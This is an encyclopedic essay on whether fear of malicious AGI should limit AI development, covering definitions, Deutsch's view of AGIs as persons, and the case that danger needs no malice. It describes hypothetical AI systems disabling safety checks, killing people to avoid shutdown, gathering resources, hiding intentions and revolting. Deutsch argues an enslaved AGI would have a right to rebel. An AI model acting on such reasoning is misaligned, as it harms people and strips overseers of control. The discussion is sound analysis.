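# Whether fear of malicious artificial general intelligence should limit its development

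## What a malicious artificial general intelligence would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work. A malicious AGI would be one that wanted to harm others, either for its own sake or out of hostility towards them. Such machines are common in fiction, and researchers, philosophers and governments now argue over whether the possibility of a real one is a reason to slow AGI research or to build every AGI to obey people. Part of the disagreement is about words, because people use the same term for quite different fears.

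### What counts as general intelligence

AGI has no generally accepted definition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a measurable one, under which an AGI matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They score systems on ten equally weighted abilities from a standard psychological model of intelligence, including reasoning, memory and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and its successor GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. These models are out of date, but the zero still matters because Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and remain badly impaired by amnesia.

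In 2018, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, plan for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking is not general, so a machine that matched it would not be general either. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that rival definitions reflect different views of what AI is for, and that the shared label creates an "illusion of consensus" about a goal researchers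 never agreed on.

All these definitions set a level of ability, but none specifies what the system would want. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the well-educated-adult definition leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted. So a machine could qualify as an AGI with no real aims, or with terrible ones. The physicist David Deutsch uses the term more narrowly, for a program that creates explanations and chooses its own aims. By his definition, a machine that could only carry out its makers' goals would not be an AGI, however well it did so.

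Some of the dangers people associate with AGI do not depend on generality. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of system that could arrive before or after AGI, including one able to engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

### Four sources of harm

Suppose a university laboratory that studies a respiratory virus hands its daily work to an AI assistant, which plans experiments, orders supplies and runs the robotic equipment. The virus then escapes and kills people.

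The assistant may have released the virus because it wanted people dead, which would be malice. Or it may have wanted results as fast as possible and switched off the containment checks because they slowed it down by hours. If it knew what might follow and the deaths did not matter to it either way, this would be indifference, which means pursuing aims without regard to whether others are harmed. The assistant may also have tried to contain the virus and failed because it trusted a faulty pressure sensor, in which case the cause was error. Or a member of staff with a grudge may have told it to open the wrong valve, and it obeyed. This would be misuse, which is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about.

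These cases differ in what the assistant would have done if it had learned in time that people would die. The mistaken assistant would have stopped. The indifferent one would have carried on, unless the deaths threatened to delay the results. The malicious one would have taken the news as confirmation that its plan was working, and if the virus had turned out to be harmless, it would have looked for another way to hurt people. In the misuse case, the person with the grudge would have looked for another way, and the assistant's part depends on whether it was able to refuse.

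Indifference is easily mistaken for malice. Suppose the assistant released the virus to kill the technicians who were about to switch it off, but wanted only to continue its work and would have been just as content to see them transferred to another building. It would have used harm as a means, without malice, though many people would call the deliberate killing evil. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), a magazine essay, has a milder example from the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan. Someone asks a machine to sell more IVF treatment, and it learns to encourage people to put off having children, so that more of them will need IVF later. Rahwan remarks that a human would have to be very villainous to think of that, but the machine needs no villainy, and its builders might not even know what it is doing.

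Shah and colleagues also sort harms under four headings, but theirs are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They define misalignment as any case in which the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, so the malicious and the indifferent assistant fall under one heading. This suits their engineering purpose, which is to group harms that call for the same defences: better training, monitoring, and limits on what the system can reach. Structural risks are harms that arise among many people, organisations or systems with no single one at fault. In the virus case, that might be a race in which every laboratory reduces its safety checks to keep up with the others.

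There is less agreement about harm from AI mistakes. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing already catches most human mistakes of that size. *What an Artificial Intelligence Researcher Fears about AI*, an essay in Scientific American, is more pessimistic. It compares AI systems with the Titanic, the space shuttle and the Chernobyl reactor, where engineers understood the parts better than the whole and small failures combined into a disaster. The two views are partly compatible, since staged release and heavy testing suit a system that nobody fully understands. They differ on whether developers under pressure will do that testing.

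### Three claims about good and evil

Someone who worries about "evil AI" might mean that AGI is inherently evil, that a particular AGI could be evil, or that an AGI could do great harm without being good or evil. People often switch between these claims, but the arguments for them have little in common.

The claim that AGI is evil as a kind is by far the most ambitious, because it requires some feature that every possible AGI would share and that would make each of them evil. A single decent AGI would refute it. The claim that a particular AGI could be evil requires only one possible machine with bad enough aims, but that machine must be a moral agent, a being that can act rightly or wrongly and be answerable for it. Philosophers disagree about whether any machine could be one. The claim that an AGI could do harm without being good or evil avoids that dispute, since the indifferent laboratory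 assistant kills the same number of people whether or not it can properly be blamed.

Even a decisive argument that AGI is not malicious as a kind would not show that every AGI will be benign, or that an indifferent one would be safe. Hardly anyone thinks human beings are evil as a kind, and we still have locks, courts and armies. Likewise, evidence that an AGI could be catastrophic is not evidence that it would hate us. The distinction also matters for policy. If the worry is that some AGIs will turn out bad, as some people do, the institutions that deal with bad people are a natural model. If the worry is indifference, the aims that developers build into the machine matter far more, and catching the culprit afterwards may be no use.

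### Alignment and subordination

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what its makers or humanity want. Subordination means designing or governing a mind so that the will of its makers or owners always overrides its own. A person can want alignment and reject subordination, though people often treat the two as one goal because an obedient machine does what its makers want.

One reason against perfect subordination is that the owner may be malicious. If the laboratory assistant's owner is the staff member with the grudge, a perfectly subordinate assistant will release the virus when asked, but one that cares about the laboratory's purpose will refuse. Another reason is that an AGI may be a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake. If it is, permanently subordinating its will to someone else's may wrong it, even if the owner is kind. Most parents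 hope their children will share their values and would be alarmed by a child who obeyed them for life.

The argument for making machines subordinate to people is that nobody can yet be sure which machines have good values. An assistant free to refuse a murderous order could also refuse a sensible one, such as an order to shut down. Prospect describes a middle course proposed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine's only goal is to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out unsure what they are. It therefore defers to people, who have information about their preferences that it lacks, and keeps checking whether it should stop.

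The phrase "its makers or humanity" also covers two groups that may want different things. An AGI that faithfully serves its user's goals can still be dangerous if the user's goals are harmful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, hold that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but that other techniques could in principle avoid this.

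### A short history of the fear

Fear of intelligent machines is older than the computer, and for most of its history it has had little to do with hatred. In Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, quoted in Prospect, a country has banned machines to avoid "creating our successors in the supremacy of the Earth". The ban rests on an evolutionary argument that machines improve faster than people do and that people already depend on them. Butler's fictional author expects the machines to treat people kindly, as useful attendants.

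Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", comes closest to malice. Its robots are artificial workers who rise up and exterminate humankind, but their hostility is that of a workforce towards its owners. One of the leaders, Radius, declares that it wants no master and would rather be master itself, which is a recognisably human grievance. Isaac Asimov, who began publishing robot stories around 1940, thought that audiences had come to expect this plot too readily. He used the phrase "Frankenstein complex" for people's dread that an artificial creature must turn on its maker. The robots in his stories follow built-in laws against harming humans, and when things go wrong, the cause is usually how the laws apply to an awkward situation.

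Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, took up the theme in a 1951 talk. He said that once machine thinking had begun, it would probably soon outstrip our own, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited *Erewhon* as the model. The machines in the talk converse with one another to sharpen their wits, and nothing suggests that they dislike us. In another broadcast that year, Turing considered keeping them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought that even then our species should feel greatly humbled.

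Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave the fear a more technical form. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want. Wiener compared the danger to fairy tales in which a wish is granted literally and ruins the person who made it. Wiener also wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Five years later I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

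Of these six writers, only Čapek imagined machines that turn on humanity out of hostility. Butler and Turing imagined people being displaced by something more capable, Wiener imagined a machine with a badly chosen purpose, and Good imagined one that might not be docile. The Scientific American essay ends with a later version of Butler's worry, the question of why a superintelligence should keep us around at all.

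### What AI systems can do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving more slowly at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked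 models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that at an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those that OpenAI records in its own work, and 41 times those that Google records. This gap is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation from benchmarks to messy work, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. They expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down. Whether today's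 systems already count as AGI depends on the definition, but the dispute is no longer about a remote future.

### Four positions

Deutsch and others hold that a general intelligence would be a person and, like any other person, neither good nor evil by nature. Others reply that a system could be dangerous without malice, because a highly capable system could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Some would keep AI a tool that answers questions and does jobs for people but has no will of its own. Others think control itself is the danger, and hold that no government, company or individual should have power over all minds, including artificial ones.

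## The view that general intelligences would be people, neither good nor evil as a kind

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computation, thinks that people who fear a malicious AGI are mostly wrong about what an AGI would be. In his narrow sense of the term, any AGI would be a person, and he sees no better reason to call artificial people evil as a kind than to call humans evil as a kind.

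Deutsch made the case in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) also published in abridged form. His *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) added proposals for how to create an AGI and live with it. In 2023 the podcaster Joseph Walker hosted a dialogue between Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker shares his optimism about human progress but doubts many of Deutsch's claims about AGI.

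### From computers to people

The argument starts with universal computers, which can run any program and so can do whatever any other computer does, given enough time and memory. Laptops come very close, and Deutsch notes that the chip in his washing machine is universal too. He holds that the laws of physics allow such a machine to imitate any physical object in any desired detail. A brain is a physical object, so some program would do everything that a brain does. AGI must therefore be possible, though the argument doesn't show how to write the program.

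Nothing can compute more than a universal computer can, and a human brain is universal, so Deutsch concludes that an AGI could not have thoughts that are closed to us. It might think faster or remember more, but people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AGIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than we are. Deutsch responded to the worry that they would grasp concepts as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. If some concept did require a special piece of brain, he argued, an artificial device could send the same signals to the rest of the brain, and a person with that device could then think the thought.

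In describing what kind of program an AGI would be, Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that can create explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses, never by simply extracting it from experience. Even imitation can depend on such guessing. To copy someone making a fire, a child has to guess why that person is cutting a groove in a piece of wood and gathering dry kindling.

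On the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2021), Deutsch contrasted this with wild gorillas that the animal behaviour researcher Richard Byrne had observed. Gorillas learn from one another a complicated series of movements for opening a difficult nut. If an injury disables a gorilla's thumb, one of the movements no longer has any effect, but the gorilla still makes it every time. Deutsch thinks this is because the gorilla never knew what the movement was for.

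In a LessWrong discussion headed *Creative blocks*, one reader of the 2012 essay objected that creativity must be some form of search, which past experience makes more efficient. Deutsch also describes the quest for understanding as a search, through a space of ideas far too large to search exhaustively, but he holds that the aims of the search are themselves ideas, which the thinker invents and revises. A chess program also searches, but its aim never changes. He argues that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining them more narrowly to moves likely to lead to that fixed aim. An AGI could decide in mid-game to go for the most interesting position, or lose interest and invent another game.

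Deutsch then argues that if all thinkers create knowledge in the same way, we need the same concepts to understand all of them, including culture, disobedience and morality, so he calls all of them people. He thinks it would be racist to deny a mind that status because it runs on silicon. Much of this is true by definition, since a program that lacked even one mental ability characteristic of people would not be an AGI in his sense. But a company might build a machine that matched a well-educated adult on every test without being a person in Deutsch's sense, and his argument gives no assurance about that machine.

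Pinker objects that a system might have general problem-solving power without feeling anything. Deutsch replies that the brain does nothing except compute. If part of its work depends on hormones and other chemicals, he argues, a computer can simulate those too, and anyone who thinks something would still be missing is a dualist, someone who believes the mind is something added to the physical world. Pinker denies that this view is dualist, because the missing element might be the physical material that brains are made of, and he doubts that anyone can ever settle the question. If Pinker is right, an AGI could create explanations without being someone we could hurt. That would weaken Deutsch's claim that enslaving it is a crime. It would do less to weaken his claim that enslaving it is dangerous, because a machine could presumably rebel without feeling anything.

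### Good and evil as properties of ideas

In the 2012 essay, Deutsch disagrees with some people about whether the problem is how to rig robots so that they can never harm humans, or how to stop them from concluding that the universe should become paperclips. He points out that a single exceptionally creative person can already be thousands of times as productive as most people, and can do enormous harm by turning to evil. Good and evil ideas have been in conflict for as long as our species has existed, and Deutsch expects the conflict to continue whatever hardware the ideas run on. On this view, whether an AGI or a human is an ally or an enemy depends on their ideas.

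For him, the practical question is how to organise society so that good ideas win, given that our conception of good is faulty and needs constant improvement. In the Oxford Martin School version of the essay, he writes that "enslave all intelligence" would be "a catastrophically wrong answer", and that enslaving all intelligence that doesn't look like us "would not be much better". The reason is that we are fallible. Suppose people in 1750 had built millions of perfectly obedient minds and fixed the respectable moral opinions of the day in them. Those minds would have helped to run the slave trade, and none could have joined the campaign against it.

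Deutsch expects there to be AGI criminals and AGI enemies of civilisation, just as there are human ones, and writes that AGIs could be very dangerous in exactly the way that humans are. The host of Audible's *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*, a podcast interview, summarises Deutsch's position as being that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans. This is a much stronger claim than that AGIs are not evil as a kind, because even if good and evil were as common among AGIs as among humans, AGIs could still be more dangerous if the evil ones were faster or more numerous.

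Deutsch answers the paperclip story, which he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, with an example from prehistory. He argues that for hundreds of thousands of years our ancestors were capable of invention but hardly invented anything, because their cultures trained every child to conform. Creativity restricted to a single purpose became bad at overcoming unexpected difficulties, and their societies stagnated. He expects an AGI with one fanatical aim to get stuck in the same way, long before it could transform the planet.

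Deutsch's history is speculative, as he partly admits when he tells Cowen that very little evidence about prehistoric ideas survives. His comparison is also weaker than it looks, because those cultures, as he describes them, punished new ideas of every kind, while a machine whose only aim was to make paperclips would use any new idea, whether in chemistry, politics or warfare, that led to more paperclips. To show that the machine would stagnate too, he needs an argument that a fixed aim stifles thought as a ban on new ideas does.

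### The machine that could not think of uranium

Deutsch came closest to giving one in his dialogue with Pinker. Pinker, citing the philosopher David Hume, said that what a system tries to achieve is separate from its ability to achieve it. Defenders of slavery falsely claimed that slaves were content, but Pinker asked why the claim couldn't be true of a machine that nobody had programmed to want what humans want. Deutsch answered that he would not call such a machine general: "if we want it to be creative, then it can't be obedient".

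Deutsch imagines a machine built in 1900 to work out how the world could have as much electricity as it wants by 2000. To keep the machine under control, its builders decide in advance which kinds of knowledge it may need and make it incapable of thinking about anything else. They would let it think about steam engines and batteries, but not uranium, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and nobody expected the properties of the uranium atom to have anything to do with the electricity supply. The machine could therefore never invent nuclear power. Adding uranium to the list would not solve the problem, because every line of progress sooner or later needs some knowledge that nobody foresaw. Deutsch also gives the example of the Second World War, in which the knowledge the winners needed included pure mathematics and skill at crossword puzzles.

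Deutsch thinks that making a machine reliably obedient means preventing it from thinking certain thoughts. He told Cowen that he imagines developers adding code that stops a line of thinking whenever it approaches something forbidden. In his view, this would make the machine far less creative, but its remaining creativity would be just as dangerous as before.

Pinker accepted that the machine would need unconstrained knowledge, but asked why it would also need unconstrained goals. A vegetarian cook can think clearly about veal, and even read a recipe for it, without ever making any. Likewise, an obedient machine might be able to think about disobeying without wishing to, and it would still have all the knowledge it needed for the electricity problem.

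Deutsch replied that a creative system always faces conflicts between goals. The machine of 1900 must decide whether to pursue steam, electrochemistry or solar energy. It needs values to make that choice, and it must be able to change them if they lead to a dead end. That is true, but these values are judgments about what is promising, and they could all change while the machine's purpose of supplying people with electricity stayed the same.

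To conclude that such a mind can't be obedient, Deutsch has to hold that whatever lets an open-ended thinker revise its other aims will in time let it revise its final aims too. This is somewhat plausible, since people often solve a problem by rejecting it. A city that asked for faster ways of clearing horse dung off the streets might end up with electric trams. But an adviser who recommends trams is still serving the city. The uranium example is a strong argument against building minds that cannot think certain thoughts, though a much weaker one against building minds with steady purposes, and it does not refute Pinker's distinction.

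Deutsch himself may leave room for such minds. Cowen asked whether it would be acceptable to make AGIs no more enslaved to their preferences than nature has made us. Deutsch said yes, but denied that nature has enslaved us. He cited the monument in Oxford to men who let themselves be burned at the stake over a religious and political quarrel that hardly anyone now cares about, and argued that their genes can't have made them do this. So it seems he could accept an AGI that began life with a strong inclination to care about people, provided it was free to examine and ultimately overrule that inclination. That freedom means developers would have no guarantee that the AGI would keep caring about people.

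### A slave revolt, or a childhood

If developers make AGIs and force them to work for us, Deutsch told Pinker, "the only possible outcome I see for that is a slave revolt". He considers this the most plausible way for AGI to cause disaster, though he guesses that we won't make that mistake. In his view, an enslaved AGI would have the same moral right to rebel as any slave, and he told Cowen that a revolt ends badly when the slaves are potentially more powerful than their masters. Unlike most people who fear an AGI catastrophe, he thinks the precautions against one could cause it. He also described *Frankenstein* to Cowen as an allegory of what happens when a parent doesn't respect their creation.

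The prediction holds only if a creative mind would come to want its freedom. Human slaves wanted theirs without needing a theory of knowledge, and even then many slave societies lasted for centuries. Pinker's contented machine would not have that desire. Deutsch's warning applies most to a developer who makes an AGI by closely copying human minds or by training it on human writing, since the AGI might also acquire the human wish for freedom.

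Deutsch proposes raising an AGI rather than controlling it. He thinks making one would be more like bringing up a child than like any other kind of programming. An AGI could not have a specification that defines the correct output for a given input, as an ordinary program does, because nobody can say in advance what ideas it ought to arrive at. Teaching it anything once it was running would be education, and also debate, in which it might turn out to be right. Constant external rewards and punishments would be "poison" to it, as he thinks they are to creative thought in humans. In his view, it should have full human rights and belong to our culture on the same terms as anyone else. Under such rights, taking away the computer it runs on would be murder, or at least false imprisonment.

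Deutsch also wants researchers to stop defining a testable objective and then training a program to meet it. He thinks that this method can't produce an AGI and that tests along the way might even be immoral. The Turing test, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine and tries to tell whether it is human, wouldn't measure progress, because there's no reason to expect that a program which fools the judge for longer is closer to being a person. A test of disobedience would be worse. He compares it to making disobedience a compulsory school subject, which pupils would obey by attending. He also opposes breeding AGIs by evolving simpler programs in a virtual world. If that worked, he writes, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because of the suffering along the way.

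Deutsch would have researchers grant rights to a program once it is a person, but he gives them no procedure for finding out when that is. He says only that he shares Turing's supposition that we will know an AGI when we see one. A laboratory following his advice would have to decide without a test when it needed the program's permission to keep debugging it.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) raised a different objection in the comments under his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, while arguing with an anonymous admirer of Deutsch. The admirer had quoted the charge that designing a "friendly" AGI means building a slave that is incapable of disagreeing with us. Häggström replied that parents also try to bring up children who share their values, so if success makes an AGI a slave, it makes a well-raised child one too. The admirer insisted that an aligned AGI would have its maker's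 goals and not its own. Häggström saw no sense in the distinction, because our goals come from our genes, upbringing and surroundings, and we still call them our own.

He's right that having been given a value doesn't make anyone a slave to it. But the childhood Deutsch has in mind differs from alignment in what follows. The grown child can argue with its parents, conclude that they were wrong and leave, and the parents have no switch to prevent it. A developer could instil good values in an AGI with or without giving it that freedom. Deutsch objects to withholding the freedom, and the comparison with children supports him on that point.

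Deutsch concedes that nobody has a foolproof way of preventing people from becoming immoral, but he thinks that open societies, which allow criticism and let people change the rules, are incredibly good at it. Democratic majorities did not tax minorities into starvation, although the argument that 51% of voters would do this to the other 49% once seemed conclusive. He told Pinker that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society. He thinks we could do even better with AGIs, because their makers will have a stake in society's survival and will know that they are doing something new.

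### Whether equal reach is enough

Häggström also objects to Deutsch's claim, in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal". Häggström says that if this followed from humans' ability to explain anything, it would also follow that he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen. An army of robots that could exterminate humanity would be unequal to us in at least one important sense.

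The admirer fairly objected that Deutsch never argued that robots couldn't wipe us out. Deutsch's claim is about what minds can come to understand, given time. But one side in a conflict may lose before it has had time to understand the other's plan. If an AGI thought a thousand times faster than a person, it would get through a year's thought in under nine hours, so it could produce overnight a plan as carefully considered as one that took its human opponents a year.

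The first of Deutsch's two replies to worries about speed is that human thought will accelerate with the same technology, as it has since the invention of writing. Patel doubts that anyone can expand the speed and memory of a human brain so easily. His doubt is reasonable, because a faster chip speeds up an artificial mind as soon as someone plugs it in, whereas connecting one to a living brain requires surgery and a good deal of neuroscience that nobody yet has. The laws of physics don't ensure that the two upgrades will arrive together.

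His other reply, with which Pinker agrees, is that much knowledge comes from experiments, which take time. An AGI that wanted to improve its own hardware would have to do science, and fast thinking wouldn't make a clinical trial or a chip factory run a thousand times faster. This is a good argument against an AGI that becomes all-powerful overnight. It is less reassuring about software, where an experiment may consist of running another program. METR estimates that Anthropic's research has roughly doubled in pace, so waiting for experiments has not prevented a large acceleration.

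Patel also pressed Deutsch on differences between people. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they too could create the theory of quantum computation. Deutsch says that, brain damage aside, they could. He thinks they lack software, by which he means ideas, interests and a culture that makes use of them. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to learn it, though nothing in his brain prevents him. Even if Deutsch is right, this example counts against the comfort he draws from universality, because two minds with the same ultimate potential may differ enormously in what they actually do, and the difference may last a lifetime.

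In the passage quoted to Häggström, an admirer of Deutsch makes the helpful comparison that an AGI with a processor a thousand times as powerful as a brain would be roughly as good as a thousand people working on something. The admirer presents this as reassuring, since the world has plenty of groups that size. But people in such a group disagree with one another, and some talk to journalists, while a single AGI may lack these checks.

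### A hundred million copies

Copying raises the same problem on a larger scale. Deutsch's figure of one dangerous child in 100 million is a rough remark from a conversation, and he must mean a danger to civilisation, because ordinary murderers are far more common. But if the figure is accurate, and a society raises 100 million AGIs as well as we raise children, each separately with its own teachers and experiences, on average one of them will be dangerous. There's about a 37% chance that none will be, and about a one in nine million chance that ten or more will be. Courts, police and the other AGIs would have a good chance of dealing with one dangerous AGI.

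Now suppose the society raises a single AGI with the same care and makes 100 million copies of the adult. The average number of dangerous minds is still one. Almost certainly every copy is safe, but there is a one in 100 million chance that every copy is dangerous, which would leave no decent AGIs to help.

Many people would accept a one in 100 million chance that an AGI copied 100 million times would be dangerous, and copying has an advantage, since whatever the makers learn about one mind applies to all of them. But those odds are doubtful, because parents have had countless generations of practice with children, who have human bodies and human needs, while nobody has yet raised an AGI. If one in a thousand early attempts produced a dangerous mind, raising 100 million AGIs separately would produce about 100,000 dangerous minds among nearly 100 million safe ones. Copying a single AGI would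 carry a one in a thousand chance that all 100 million were dangerous, which is a far worse gamble.

The example is exaggerated in one respect, because copies begin to differ as soon as they have different experiences, and some might come to reject what the others believe. Minds with separate upbringings could also share a flaw if they all came from the same design. But Deutsch can't dismiss the problem by saying that copies share only their hardware, because he holds that good and evil belong to ideas, and copying a mind copies its ideas.

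The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that an AGI would be impossible to punish, since it could always survive as a copy, and so could never make a credible promise. Deutsch answered that copying would be very costly for the AGI, because a running copy needs hardware and must share the original's possessions. He added that courts could fine a criminal AGI, which would reduce its access to physical resources. He compared an AGI that kept a backup to escape the consequences of a crime to a gangster boss who sends underlings to commit crimes and take the blame, which the law already has ways of dealing with.

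These are sensible replies to Dennett, but they don't address the case of the 100 million. The cost of a copy deters an AGI that must pay for it, but not a company that rents out copies and charges customers for the hardware, which is how AI companies already run their models. Fines and liability depend on a legal system stronger than the defendant. That is a safe assumption for one criminal but doubtful for 100 million who agree with one another and may have taken over much of the economy's work.

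Deutsch's own programme offers a better answer than his remarks on liability do. If an AGI were a person with rights, no company could copy it at will, and a society that raised many AGIs separately would get the variety that makes human evil manageable. But that society would have to give up copying, the cheapest way of making more AGIs. In 2012 Deutsch listed some of the puzzles that would follow and left them open. He asked whether two copies still executing identical steps are one person or two, whether they get one vote or two, whether deleting one is murder or a minor assault, and whether billions of AGIs created by a rogue programmer would all get the vote. If a democracy gave 100 million copies of one AGI a vote each, a single mind could decide the next election.

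### Whether present systems are people in this sense

Deutsch thinks that no AGI exists at present, so he doesn't think anyone is enslaving one. Clifford Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch argued that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He said the two are opposites as computer programs, because an AI improves as its makers narrow what it can do, while an AGI must be able to consider anything. On this view, present systems can't be victims, and Deutsch writes that giving humiliating tasks to Apple's assistant Siri may be weird but isn't immoral.

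Language models haven't changed Deutsch's mind. Angus Colwell's Spectator profile *David Deutsch* (2025) reports him as saying in December 2025 that AI companies are nowhere near AGI and that large language models are not the way to achieve it. He granted that the models can seem human, but compared people impressed by this to people who anthropomorphise their pets. When Pinker called a ChatGPT poem on Deutsch's website pretty creative, Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

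Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch what would persuade him that a model was a general intelligence, in an exchange that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity* quotes Altman's example of a future model, GPT-8, that worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would unite quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He holds that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, and that we recognise people as general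 intelligences by their stories.

This was a notable concession from someone who says that testing for AGI is hopeless, and it relies heavily on the story. A language model can already give a fluent account of why it chose a problem, whether or not it chose anything. The story would be evidence only if it were true, and checking that would require knowing what went on inside the model or what its users had told it to do.

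No model had solved quantum gravity by the end of 2026, but AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs are awkward for Deutsch because developers trained the models by the method he says researchers must drop, setting objectives and rewarding success, and the models still produced arguments that no human had thought of. It's hard to equate that with a calculator printing an unfamiliar number. The proofs also support Pinker's side of the uranium dispute, because the systems were working on questions that people had posed and found the ideas they needed without anyone listing them in advance.

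However, the proofs fall short of what Deutsch asks for. The theorems had been open questions for decades, so the proofs don't show a machine noticing a problem that nobody had seen and deciding that it mattered. Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because another program can check a formal proof line by line. No program could check a theory of quantum gravity that way. A writer at The Deep Dish who is sympathetic to Deutsch had already expected AI to reach "god-tier" performance in well-specified domains without becoming able to tackle every problem. The proofs also don't refute Deutsch's prediction, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, that artificial mathematicians will never use arguments that humans are inherently incapable of understanding, because people may come to understand a proof that baffles them today by studying it.

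Another prediction from the same passage has held up less well. Deutsch wrote that super-fast AIs would never search the internet by scanning billions of documents creatively for meaning, because they would not want to do this any more than humans do. Language models now routinely search and summarise documents. He could reply that they don't do it creatively, and so are not the AIs he meant. That is consistent, but a defender could say the same about any task a machine performs willingly. No obedient machine, however inventive, could then count against the claim that creative minds don't obey.

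Much of his advice depends on AGI being far away. He told Pinker that hiring AGI safety researchers now is like hiring starship safety researchers, since nobody knows what technology a starship will use. He thinks ordinary engineering standards are enough for existing AI, as with driverless cars. If he is wrong about language models, and some descendant of them becomes a person by his definition, then by his own account its makers will be keeping a slave while following his assurance that it is only a program.

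## The view that the danger needs no malice

Pinker thinks a machine could be extremely capable and still keep whatever purpose its makers gave it. The people who worry most about superintelligence agree, and that is much of why they worry. They include Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think a superintelligence could kill everyone without malice, because we were in the way. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay written mainly by Rob Bensinger, compares us to the crabgrass on a construction site. The builders have nothing against the crabgrass, but they won't move the building to save it.

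Yudkowsky made the case in four steps, which the economist Bryan Caplan quoted and answered on his blog in 2016. First, intelligence can serve any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice. Second, almost any goal gives an AI reason to gather resources and hide its intentions, so it "doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you". Third, an AI may improve very quickly, or end up far more capable than we are. Fourth, unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice and that they would seek resources, but he rejected the rest.

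### All possible minds

Yudkowsky warns against making claims about all possible minds. If a trillion bits are enough to describe a mind, there are two to the trillionth power possible descriptions. A claim that every such mind has some feature has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has it has that many chances to be true. So it would be rash to say that every superintelligence would see that killing us is wrong, or that every AGI would be evil.

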